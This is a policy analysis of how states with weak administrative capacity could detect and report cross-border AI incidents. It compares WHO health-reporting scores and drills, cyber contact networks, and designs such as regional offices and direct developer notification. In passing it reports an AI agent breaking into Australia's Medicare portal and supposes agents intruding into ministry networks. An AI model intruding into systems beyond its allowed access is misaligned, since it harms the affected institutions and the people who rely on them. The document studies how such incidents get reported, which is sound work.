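The next table keeps the same averages but divides the states into two equal groups. In the first group each of the five steps works 90% of the time, and the second route finds 90% of events. In the second group the figures are 58% and 10%.

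| | Focal point reports | Second route finds | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered states | 59% | 90% | 96% |
| Poorly covered states | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Average | 33% | 50% | 56% |

The average of 56% is not far below the 66% in the simpler calculation, so a central body that looked only at the total might be fairly satisfied, even though it would miss about five in six events in half of its member states. It could also take the lack of reports from those states as a sign of safety, since neither route would prompt it to ask.

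A state could fall into the second group because the same problem affects both routes. A country with few journalists often has few regulators too. A foreign database whose software does not monitor the local language will miss the same complaints that the developer's staff cannot read. Some unofficial reports also start with an official one. Bahk and colleagues note that ProMED, an email service for disease news that counts as an unofficial source, sometimes passes on a government's own statement. In Wuhan, a public bulletin alerted WHO. Reports like these do not appear when the local authorities publish nothing.

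The reporting routes are more independent for some kinds of AI incident than for others. If an agent breaks into a ministry's network, the developer's logs record it regardless of how much press the country has, so requiring developers to disclose such intrusions would help poorly covered states the most. If a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language with few speakers online, the focal point, the press, the databases and the developer could all miss it for the same reason. Another route that worked in English would not help. A local person who could recognise the problem and knew where to report it would add more than a second global database.

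## Measuring a state's capacity to report

A central body that receives no reports from a state needs a way to judge whether that state would have reported an incident if one had happened. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), states have graded their own capacities on a standard WHO questionnaire since 2010, and outside experts have graded many states since 2016. Most of these grades depend on what a state has, such as a law, an office or a written procedure. WHO also has some evidence on whether focal points respond when it contacts them, and this evidence is less reassuring than the grades.

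### Two ways of grading a state

The IHR require every state to build core capacities to detect, assess, report and respond to dangerous events. Only 42 of 192 WHO members (22%) had met the requirements by the original deadline of June 2012, and 127 still had not by the end of 2015 (Suthar, Allen and colleagues, 2017, *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations*). After the West African Ebola epidemic, a review committee advised WHO to stop relying only on self-assessment. WHO now has two main measures of these capacities, which *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares.

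| | Annual self-assessment (SPAR) | Joint External Evaluation (JEE) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, every year | No, but WHO recommends one every four to five years |
| Who scores? | The state's own officials, from several sectors | Outside experts working with national officials |
| Scale | Levels 1 to 5, converted to 20–100% | Levels 1 to 5 |
| Coverage in the latest edition | 15 capacities, 35 indicators | 19 technical areas |

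WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026) reports that 195 states submitted a self-assessment in 2025 and 20 went through a JEE. A WHO report to its annual assembly puts the number of self-assessments at 191 (Ramakrishnan, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, 2026).

In Sierra Leone, the self-assessment takes two or three days. Officials from human health, animal health, the environment and national security meet with WHO and other partners. Small groups discuss each indicator and the evidence for a score, then the whole meeting decides the scores by consensus (*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*). The group can correct one official's overly optimistic score, but colleagues who work together all year may be reluctant to give each other low scores.

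Both measures have indicators for the law, the focal point and early warning surveillance, which is the work of spotting unusual events. To help states improve, WHO's *IHR Coordination, National IHR Focal Point Functions and Advocacy* lists what a focal point needs at each level. The main items are:

| Level | The focal point |
|---|---|
| 1. No capacity | Does not exist, or is one person without legal authority or resources |
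| 2. Limited | Is an office available at all hours, with written duties, procedures and an up-to-date contact list |
| 3. Developed | Has legal authority and money for its basic functions, and regularly tests its procedures |
| 4. Demonstrated | Takes part in exercises, trains its staff, and is known to senior officials in other ministries |
| 5. Sustainable | Has lasting funds and staff, leads risk assessments, and fixes the weaknesses it finds |

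Legal authority appears only at level 3, so an office could reach level 2 without the power to require anyone to give it information. The list also sets no minimum share of messages that the office must answer on time.

The percentages are easy to misread because level 1 counts as 20%. A state with no capacity in any area would score 20%, and the midpoint of the scale is 60%.

### Scores in poorer states

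The global average was 63% in 2025, just above level 3, according to Statistics Denmark's *Target 3.d*. It had been 76% in 2015 and 2016. The largest fall, from 71% to 61%, came in 2018, when WHO replaced the questionnaire, and states probably did not lose that much capacity in a year. The current edition of the questionnaire dates from 2021, and the average has stayed between 63% and 66% since then.

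Averages can also change because different states reply. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average self-score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. But the 18 states that reported in all three years averaged 71%, 72% and 72%. The regional average fell because the 2023 figure included states that had not reported in 2022, most of them small Pacific islands with low scores. A central body that averaged only the scores it received would therefore overstate the capacity of the whole network.

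Some individual scores moved a lot. Vanuatu's fell from 74% to 54% in one year, and Kiribati's from 64% to 40% in two. A very small administration can lose real capacity that quickly if a few people leave, but new officials may also have scored more strictly.

The next table shows eight of the 2024 self-assessments in WHO's *SPAR* listings.

| State | Focal point | Legal instruments | All capacities |
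|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Thailand | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Sri Lanka | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| Tajikistan | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Sudan | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| Timor-Leste | 80% | 60% | 51% |
| Syria | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| Suriname | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Sudan, in the second year of a civil war, gave its own focal point the same score that Switzerland gave its own. Sudan's score may be accurate, since a few officials with telephones can keep working when hospitals cannot, but nobody can tell from the score alone. Tajikistan, Sudan and Timor-Leste all rated their focal points well above their laws. Similarly, most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention named an office more readily than they passed the required legislation.

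The Democratic Republic of the Congo followed the same pattern in 2022. It scored 36% overall, and its highest score was 60%, for coordination and focal point functions (*Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC*). It rated itself as having no capacity at border posts or in food safety, animal diseases and radiation emergencies. An office in that position might have few reports to send, even if it sends them promptly.

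Outside evaluations show large gaps too. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* covers the first 55 states evaluated. A large majority scored below level 4 on most indicators, and states in WHO's African and South-East Asia regions scored lowest. In Yemen, researchers who applied the Joint External Evaluation's 49 indicators in 2019 found no capacity on 17 and limited capacity on 18 (*Mind the gap*).

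*Investing in global health security* estimates that bringing every state to level 4 on every JEE indicator would cost $124 billion over five years. In low-income countries, the cost would be about $13 per person per year. Most of this money would pay for things other than a reporting office, but the office depends on laboratories and surveillance staff to find outbreaks.

### When states and outside experts disagree

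States used to rate themselves much more generously than outsiders did. In 2017 they gave themselves an average of 83% for surveillance and 73% for legislation, while the JEE averages were equivalent to 66% and 54% (*Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*). The comparison is rough because the self-scores cover 163 states and the JEE scores cover 74.

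Bishowkarma and colleagues made a better comparison by pairing the two scores for the same state in the same year, which gave 108 pairs from 93 states between 2016 and 2023. Self-scores were 13 points higher on average, but the gap shrank from 20 points (a whole level) in 2016–2017 to 6 points in the latest editions. In those editions, 25 of the 28 indicators that could be matched showed no statistically significant difference. The three exceptions included the focal point's functions.

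This exception matters for reporting. Over the whole period, states rated their focal points higher than outsiders did. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that outsiders may look for evidence that a capacity works, whereas officials may accept that it exists. The accuracy of a self-assessment also depends partly on how well the focal point knows the scoring tool, so the office is helping to assess itself.

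The improvement elsewhere is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Only 22 evaluations used the latest editions, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers all work for WHO, which designed both tools.

The researchers also conclude that the two scores agree well for low-capacity states, and that low scores therefore identify genuine gaps. Low scores plausibly do identify genuine gaps, but the method cannot show that low-capacity states rate themselves accurately, because the researchers grouped states by the average of the two scores. If a state gave itself 80% and the evaluators gave it 30%, the average would be 55%, and the state would appear in the middle group. Only states that both sides had marked low could appear in the low group, so some agreement there was guaranteed.

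Outside experts can be wrong as well. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*, a study of South Sudan's evaluation, acknowledges that the scoring was subjective and that participants from outside the health sector did not fully understand the scope of the questions. The evaluations are also open to a political objection. In *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities*, Legge (2025) sees them as growing out of criticism aimed largely at low-income countries. A poor state has the right to decline an evaluation, and may do so if it sees the evaluation as an inspection.

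### Do the scores predict performance?

The review committee on COVID-19 found that core capacity scores alone were a poor predictor of how countries responded to the pandemic. Bishowkarma and colleagues cite several studies that found no clear link between either set of scores and COVID-19 outcomes. Similarly, many countries with high scores on the Global Health Security Index, which uses some of the JEE's measures, struggled to control the virus.

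Other evidence is more favourable. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease threats. Wealth may explain part of this, because rich countries tend to have both higher scores and better sanitation. But states with weak surveillance probably miss some threats, which would make the true association stronger than the recorded one.

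None of these studies tested whether states report on time. Pandemic deaths depend on the age of the population, the hospitals, the government's decisions and whether people follow its advice, and a focal point controls none of these. A state could notify WHO within hours and then handle the outbreak badly. So the COVID-19 results are only weak evidence against using the scores to predict reporting, and no evidence for it.

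Ledesma and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Bishowkarma and colleagues cite, found that better-prepared countries had more complete data on COVID-19 infections and deaths. Preparedness may help a state count and report even where it does not visibly reduce deaths. More complete counting could also make the COVID-19 comparisons misleading, because a country that counts more of its deaths looks worse than one that misses them.

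WHO could test directly whether an office that scores 100% answers faster than one that scores 40% by comparing each state's focal point score with the share of verification requests it answers on time. In 2025 WHO sent states 255 such requests, and they answered 61% within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan. That share is almost the same as in the Western Pacific emails, but it comes from far more requests. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO's report does not explain what happened to the other 100 or so.

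### Ringing the office

WHO's Western Pacific office first ran a drill called IHR Exercise Crystal in 2008, and it has taken place in every year but one since. It checks whether WHO can reach focal points and whether they notify WHO of an invented event. In recent years it has also checked whether they contact other agencies, with the organisers sometimes playing the other agency. The table shows the last four exercises for which results are available. The percentages are shares of the offices that took part.

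| Year | Invented event | Took part, of 37 | Reached by telephone | Notified WHO | Contacted another agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | New influenza | 27 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| 2022 | New influenza | 24 | 50% | 96% | 88% |
| 2023 | Radiological event | 33 | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| 2024 | Oropouche virus, spread by insects | 35 | 60% | 57% | 66% |

WHO could reach all of these offices by email. It reached an average of 64% by telephone across the 16 exercises, although the IHR require a focal point to be reachable at all times. The telephone result matters more for urgent reports because an email can go unread overnight, as OpenAI's message to Services Australia did.

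The 2023 exercise is the most relevant to AI because an AI focal point would need outside help with almost every incident. In the exercise, most offices notified WHO, but only about half contacted another agency, even though a health ministry would need help from radiation experts.

The drill probably overstates how well the offices perform. They have accepted an invitation, so they know that an exercise is coming, and the percentages leave out those that stayed away. In 2022, 13 of the 37 countries and territories did not take part, so the drill did not test whether WHO could reach them by phone. Absence does not always indicate weakness, since at least five countries missed the 2019 exercise because they were dealing with real measles outbreaks.

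Drills also tend to cover the events that offices know best. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* examines exercises held between 2016 and 2019. Forty-five of them (80%) tested coordination and focal point functions, but only two tested chemical events and one tested a radiation emergency.

### Timing real events: 7-1-7

The 7-1-7 target applies to real outbreaks. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible public health authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete the first response steps within seven days of notifying them.

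Splitting the time this way shows where the delays occurred. Mondor and colleagues found a median of 37 days for African governments, but that figure cannot show whether patients came late to a clinic, a laboratory was slow or a minister held back the announcement, and each problem needs a different remedy.

The 7-1-7 method costs little to use because it needs only four dates, but those dates may be missing. A busy clinic may not have recorded when somebody first suspected an outbreak. An outbreak's start date is often an estimate, and an official can improve a country's result by choosing a later one. In 2025 WHO examined whether 7-1-7 could feasibly be applied to past outbreaks in 17 African countries, and it also worked on a version for cholera (WHO).

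A more basic weakness is that 7-1-7 covers only events that somebody detected. A country that found two outbreaks quickly and missed ten others would have a perfect record.

The Medicare portal breach shows how the target would work for AI. Detection took up to 54 days against a target of seven, and notification took at least 29 days against a target of one. Australia would score badly, although OpenAI was responsible for both delays. An AI version would need to time the developer and the state separately, or it would penalise states for delays they could not control.

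### What the AI and cybersecurity indices count

Several existing measures might seem to offer a ready-made score for AI.

- The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how well placed governments are to use AI in public services.
- UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is a country study, not a ranking. It covers a country's laws, society, education and research, economy and technical infrastructure.
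- The Global Cybersecurity Index, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), covers laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and cooperation. It relies largely on a questionnaire that governments answer.

A government could score well on the first measure by putting AI into many of its services, which would give it more incidents to report without making it better at reporting them. UNESCO's study could show that a country has no law on AI harms, so the study would be a useful starting point for a ministry planning an office. The ITU's index is the closest to incident reporting because it includes national CERTs.

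None of the three involves sending a government an urgent message and timing the reply. The World Internet Conference's grades come closer to such a test, because they depend partly on whether an authority has dealt with an actual AI incident.

### A test for each step

A central body for AI could separately measure the six steps that a report must get through, asking for a document or running a test for each.

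| Step | Evidence on paper | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An office exists and has powers | A law names the office | Ask a company for records under the law and see whether they arrive |
| 2. Someone detects the event | Guidance for hospitals and ministries | Check whether anyone in the country noticed incidents that a developer later disclosed |
| 3. The office hears of it | A rule that requires reports | Have a hospital submit an invented case and see whether it reaches the office |
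| 4. The office judges it notifiable | A decision instrument | Compare the office's answers on invented cases with those of experts |
| 5. The office gets clearance | A written procedure with a time limit | Record the days between the draft report and its release |
| 6. The office sends the report and stays available | Registered contact details | Telephone at night without warning |

The survey of IHR focal points found that many needed other ministries' permission to notify WHO, which a contact list would not show. A new office should still have documents like this, but they are easier to collect than evidence that the office can report.

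Averaging the six results would be a mistake. If five steps work every time and clearance works 20% of the time, the average is 87%, but only 20% of reports get through. SPAR's overall percentage is also an average, although its levels are not probabilities. A ministry would learn more about what to fix from the lowest of the six results.

The tests also have to be frequent enough that an unreliable office is unlikely to pass them all by chance. An office that answers 60% of night calls would have a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of passing all four quarterly tests in a year, but only a 0.2% chance of passing 12 monthly tests. Even an office with two staff could easily handle 12 short calls a year, whereas a full exercise with several ministries might be realistic only once a year.

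Publishing each state's results would put pressure on governments, but some might then refuse the tests, as they can refuse a JEE. A government that expects help for a weak office also has a reason to look weak. The Pandemic Fund, for example, which pays for preparedness, uses a WHO measure of risk and need to guide its grants. Unannounced calls make it harder for an office to look stronger than it is, because no one will answer if the office is unstaffed.

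## Ways to organise AI reporting where capacity is low

A low-capacity state can set up AI reporting without building every part of the system itself. It can give the work to a new authority or an existing office, share an office with its neighbours, or rely on foreign developers to report directly. An international agreement could also require less of states that develop and host little AI. These five designs help at different steps in the reporting process, and a state could combine several of them.

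| Design | Who reports to whom | What the state must supply | What it strengthens most | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New national AI authority | Companies and public bodies tell the authority, which notifies the central body | A law, a budget and specialist staff | Legal powers and expert judgement | The law or the money never arrives |
| Focal point inside a CERT or telecoms regulator | The same, through an office that already exists | A wider mandate and one or two more people | Hearing of cyber incidents and sending reports | Harms that involve no cyberattack |
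| Regional office | National contacts tell the regional office, which notifies the central body | A reachable contact and a share of the cost | Expert judgement and night cover | National officials do not answer, or neighbours distrust each other |
| Direct reporting by developers | The developer tells the central body and the affected state | An address that somebody monitors | Detection | The developer cannot see the harm or does not report it |
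| Graded duties | Every state reports what it can see, and host states also report on developers | More from states that develop or host more AI | Legal powers in the states that most need them | States that use a lot of AI but develop none |

### A new national authority

The available cost figures come from rich countries. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a voluntary AI incident reporting hub for the United States would cost $10–25 million a year. The lower figure is based on the initial funding of the American AI Safety Institute. The upper figure draws on a compulsory cyber reporting programme that received $73.9 million in 2024, but the paper does not explain how $25 million was derived from it. A small state would handle far fewer reports, so its authority should cost much less. However, some costs do not shrink with population, such as staffing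 a desk day and night, which takes at least five people in any country.

The state must also decide whether the authority should be able to punish the companies that report to it. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages companies from volunteering information. American aviation separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports and remove the names. The aviation regulator generally cannot use these reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, so a neutral recipient is evidently not enough to make companies take part.

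A low-capacity state could rarely afford two new bodies, but it could divide the roles between existing ones. The CERT could receive voluntary reports while a regulator keeps the power to demand records. This would also make regulators less likely to avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, a second problem that Wei and Heim describe.

The main drawback of a new authority is that it takes time to set up. Kenya's bill to create one has not yet passed, and a state in that position needs another contact for AI incident reports in the meantime.

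### A focal point inside an existing office

Botswana might build an AI focal point on its national cyber incident team, which already has a working office and contacts abroad. The team works inside the communications regulator, and it has named both diplomatic and technical contacts for the UN's cyber directory, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a transcript of talks held in July 2026. The team also exchanges information with other southern African states and with AfricaCERT, a continental network.

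However, it would start with few contacts in hospitals or welfare offices. People tend to complain to whoever is closest. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A focal point that relied on the public to contact it directly would probably miss most incidents, so it needs clinics, banks and ministries to pass complaints on.

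The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each one to the agency responsible. A CERT could likewise accept reports outside its own field, for example by forwarding a report about a medical chatbot to the health ministry. It could do this without medical experts of its own, as long as someone at the ministry responded to the reports it forwarded.

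Adding duties to an existing office can also overload it. Vanuatu told the UN meeting that the same handful of officials often have to run every international cyber channel, including the UN directory, a separate round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct links between CERTs. It asked for clear guidance on what each channel is for and for the same contacts across channels where possible. An AI network would add another channel, and in a large AI-driven cyberattack the same two or three people could receive requests through all of them at once.

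Vanuatu also pointed out that governments in its region already exchange information within hours of a cyclone. In a small island state, the disaster office may be the only civilian office staffed at night, so it might be a better place than the digital ministry for a telephone line for reporting AI incidents.

### How quickly two cyber networks answer

The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents is probably the closest working model for a worldwide list of AI contacts. Joining is voluntary, and each state can name diplomatic and technical contacts. Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026) recounts that a UN expert group proposed the directory in 2015, governments agreed to create it in 2022, and it opened in May 2024 with 92 states. It had 112 by December 2024 and 125 by July 2026, so growth had slowed with about a third of the UN's 193 members still missing. *Global intergovernmental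 points of contact directory*, a notice from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests that some states may not know about the directory or may lack the capacity to name anyone.

Every six months, the UN's disarmament office emails all the contacts without announcing the exact time and asks them to reply within 48 hours. On 10 December 2024 it wrote to 281 contacts. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), 179 of them (64%) replied on time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply. The published figures do not account for the other 13.

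The results look better when counted by state. All the contacts replied in 46 states, some replied in another 46, and none replied in 20. The UN could reach somebody in 92 of the 112 participating states, but those 92 are less than half of its members. In the 46 states where only some contacts replied, naming more than one person may have kept the state reachable. An AI network could require this from the start, as it takes little effort.

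Some contacts may have failed to reply for trivial reasons. The test took place close to Christmas, and the disarmament office asked contacts to save its address so that its messages would not go to junk mail. Russia gave other explanations at the July 2026 meeting, saying that some states had named people without the authority to cooperate and that some governments had ignored its requests for political reasons. Russia is not a neutral source, since many governments have accused it of cyberattacks. But a reply to a test email only shows that somebody reads the inbox, and a government could answer every test and still refuse to help with a real case.

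The second network belongs to the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. Article 35 requires each member to have a contact available at all hours, mainly to help with investigations and electronic evidence. The Council of Europe (2023) tested these contacts on 7 June 2023, and they replied much faster.

| | UN directory, December 2024 | Budapest network, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
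| Basis | Voluntary | Treaty duty |
| States with contacts | 112 | 68 |
| Usual contact | Diplomats and technical staff | Police |
| Replies | 64% of contacts within 48 hours | 62% of states within one hour |

Of the 68 states, 24 replied within 15 minutes. One likely reason is that 58 of the network's 80 contact points are in police forces, which usually have officers on duty at night. Police forces also use the network for real investigations, whereas a contact in the UN directory might receive messages only during tests. The comparison is rough because it counts contacts in one network and states in the other, and uses one test from each. States that joined a demanding treaty may also have stronger administrations than the average UN member.

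An AI focal point could use a police or CERT telephone line at night and have the officer on duty wake the right official. Police would be the wrong people to assess most AI incidents themselves, since problems such as a faulty benefits system are not crimes.

The Budapest network is also open to small states. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) lists Vanuatu and São Tomé and Príncipe among the network's new members. In May 2026 Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party to the Budapest Convention (CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026)).

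These laws have spread faster than chemical weapons laws. The Council of Europe counted 134 states that had updated their criminal law in line with the convention by December 2025, 64 more than in 2013. The number of states with complete chemical weapons laws rose by 23 over almost the same period. The two counts use different standards, so the comparison is rough. Part of the difference may be that governments find it easier to pass a law that their own police need regularly.

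Central bodies can run short of money too. In 2026 the Council of Europe warned that funding for the project that supports the convention's committee would run out by January 2027. The UN held its first exercise for the cyber directory in English only, partly because of its finances, which must have made it harder for some of the states that most needed the practice.

### A regional office

Suppose ten small states each want a desk staffed day and night. Separately, they would need at least 50 people in total. A shared desk at a regional office would need five, and two contacts in each state would bring the total to 25. The office could also employ a few AI specialists whom none of the states could afford alone. Their help would be most useful in deciding whether an event is notifiable.

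Other steps would remain national. The regional desk could take a call at night, but it would then have to reach someone in the country concerned. It could not demand a company's records unless its members gave it that power, as EU states have done with the AI Office. A minister could still hold up clearance. The desk might even add a delay if it only passed reports from the state to the central body, so members should let it send a first notice without asking each government for clearance.

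Pacific states already have some practice in cooperating on incidents. Tonga set up its CERT in 2016 and has since worked with the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, in which the region's incident teams share information. Tonga told the UN meeting that it got help quickly through these established relationships when attackers hit its health system in 2025, and that it later joined Australia and New Zealand in naming those responsible. This is one government's account of a success and does not show how often such requests fail, but it suggests that a very small state can get skilled help quickly when the people involved already know each other.

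Other regions have similar arrangements. An ECOWAS directive provides for diplomatic and technical contacts in the bloc's West African member states. Southern African states have a joint network of incident teams, and South-East Asian states are bringing a regional CERT into operation. The African Group at the UN wants links between regional contact networks and the global directory. Similar links for AI reporting could let a small office report each incident only once.

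The European think tank interface argues that regional organisations are closer to national authorities than global forums, can allow for differences in cyber capacity, and can usefully bring together neighbours whose relations are strained. That last point may hold for a discussion forum, but a reporting office handles more sensitive material. A government might not want officials from a rival neighbour to read that an AI agent has entered its tax system. Funding is another difficulty. Australia pays for a rapid cyber assistance programme in the Pacific, and a regional AI office that relied on one donor could shrink if the donor's priorities changed.

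### Direct reports from developers

When only the developer holds the evidence, the quickest design is for it to tell the affected state and the central body at the same time. The state then needs little more than someone who can read the notice and act on it, because nobody there has to detect the event or persuade a ministry to report it.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a detailed incident regime for the United States. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could then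 coordinate an emergency response and investigate with access to the model.

This definition is useful because it does not depend on seeing harm abroad. If a company had claimed that its model could not break into a well-defended network and then learned that the model had done so, the company would have to report it wherever the network was. But the proposal has two gaps for low-capacity states. The report goes to the company's own government, which might not pass it on. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so as written it would not have covered the Medicare portal breach, because the agent in that breach was an internal model.

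Because companies control most information about how AI systems behave and fail, Chatham House, a British policy institute, wants them to expand their emergency channels with governments and build similar channels along their supply chains. It cites national AI safety institutes as bodies that already encourage such contact, but most low-capacity states do not have one. These states would need either their own channel or a promise that another country's institute would forward warnings to them.

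The number of channels is a practical problem. If ten leading developers each had to keep a current contact for 193 governments, they would maintain 1,930 entries in total. If a central body kept the list, each government would update one entry and each developer would consult one list. The existing UN directory could not take on this role as it stands, because it connects governments with one another. Dominioni notes that during the directory's negotiation, states including China and the United States were cautious about proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts. These two countries host most of the leading AI developers, so their agreement would matter most.

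There is some evidence that compulsory reporting by companies works. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. On average, these laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The same research found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by about 13%. An AI rule that exempted "internal testing" or "public data" could create a similar gap.

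Wei and Heim also suggest that companies should report severe AI incidents soon after discovery and add details later. OpenAI did the opposite in the Medicare case. A short first notice would suit a small office as long as it included steps for the office to take, such as preserving its logs or disconnecting a server. A stream of vague notices would be harder to handle. In discussing the UN directory, Australia similarly urged states to keep their requests proportionate and consider smaller states' limited capacity.

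Direct reporting works best alongside a local office, because even a perfect developer channel would miss most incidents involving downloaded models and harms that look normal in the logs.

### Duties that grow with a state's AI industry

The CWC requires less of states that have no declarable chemical industry. An AI agreement could do something similar, for example by using the scale below.

| State | Duties |
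|---|---|
| Every state | Keep two working contacts, pass warnings on, answer the central body's questions and report visible harm |
| States that rely on AI in important services | Also require the operators of those services to report failures |
| States that host large data centres | Also be able to order a company to preserve its logs and hand them over |
| States that host leading developers | Also require developers to report within a fixed time, and warn every affected state |

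Two people in an existing ministry could do the work in the first row if another office answered the telephone at night. The work in the last row requires lawyers, technical experts and a credible threat of penalties, which the states concerned can mostly provide.

A scale based only on development and hosting would leave out the second row, even though a state with no AI developer can still depend on foreign systems, as in the earlier example of the unpaid benefits. But dependence is harder to measure than the number of data centres, and a government may not know which of its suppliers have added AI to their products.

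The boundaries between rows would also need regular review. A country could move up a row when a single foreign company opened a data centre, years before its parliament passed the necessary law. In the meantime, the government could make the company's permit conditional on its agreeing to preserve and disclose logs. This would be quicker than writing a statute, although a government competing for the investment may hesitate to ask.

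Negotiating such a scale could take a long time. The much simpler cyber directory took nine years from proposal to launch. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that governments can adopt them quickly when the politics change. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain greenhouse gases and built on a draft that had been ready for years. It also says that international organisations can write protocols for themselves without waiting for a treaty, and suggests that the UN's technology office could write one for cross-border AI incidents. Such a protocol could list contacts and set out who calls whom, but it could not oblige a company to report.

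### Should every state belong?

Some would begin with the few states that host the leading developers. These states can compel the companies to disclose information and can interpret the technical evidence. They would be the first to learn of the most dangerous events, such as the theft of a model's weights. A small group can also keep a secret more easily, which matters if a report describes a weakness that attackers could still use. Chatham House similarly thinks that cross-border teams of technical experts are most feasible among allied countries whose institutes already trust each other and share intelligence, and that a formal international organisation would be harder to achieve in present politics.

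Supporters of this approach can also cite the UN's test, in which 20 participating states did not answer. Adding 68 more states, some of which may have nobody to name as a contact, could lower the response rate further. Money spent on contacts who never reply might do more good if it paid for inspectors in the countries with developers.

Others, with experience of emergency response, have called for each government to name AI officials who can be reached around the clock, as humanitarian organisations do. Their strongest argument is that AI can cause harm outside the developer's country. Australia hosts none of the leading developers, yet an AI agent broke into its Medicare portal. The next state affected could have far less capacity, and a warning would be of little use if nobody there could receive it.

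A closed group would also depend on host governments to report problems with their own most valuable companies, and those governments might delay a warning for commercial reasons. States outside the group could not easily tell whether they had heard everything, so they might refuse to share local evidence, including the small clusters of harm that a developer cannot see. Argentina made a similar point about the cyber directory when it told the UN that regular tests would not be enough unless states also had the confidence to use it.

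The case for relying on a small group of states is strong when the aim is to compel developers to report, but much weaker when deciding who should receive warnings. A host government can investigate a theft of model weights without 192 partners, but it cannot protect a hospital in another country if it has no contact there to warn. Every state could have a contact point while only a few impose legal duties on developers, and the first row of the scale above would cost most states little.

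That would still leave disagreement over how much to tell everyone. A notice sent to 193 governments will probably leak, and one without technical details may not be enough for a small state to protect itself. One compromise is to send every affected state a short notice with instructions and give the full details only to teams that can use them. A low-capacity state would then have to trust instructions it could not check, and would be more likely to do so if it had helped write the rules for sending them.
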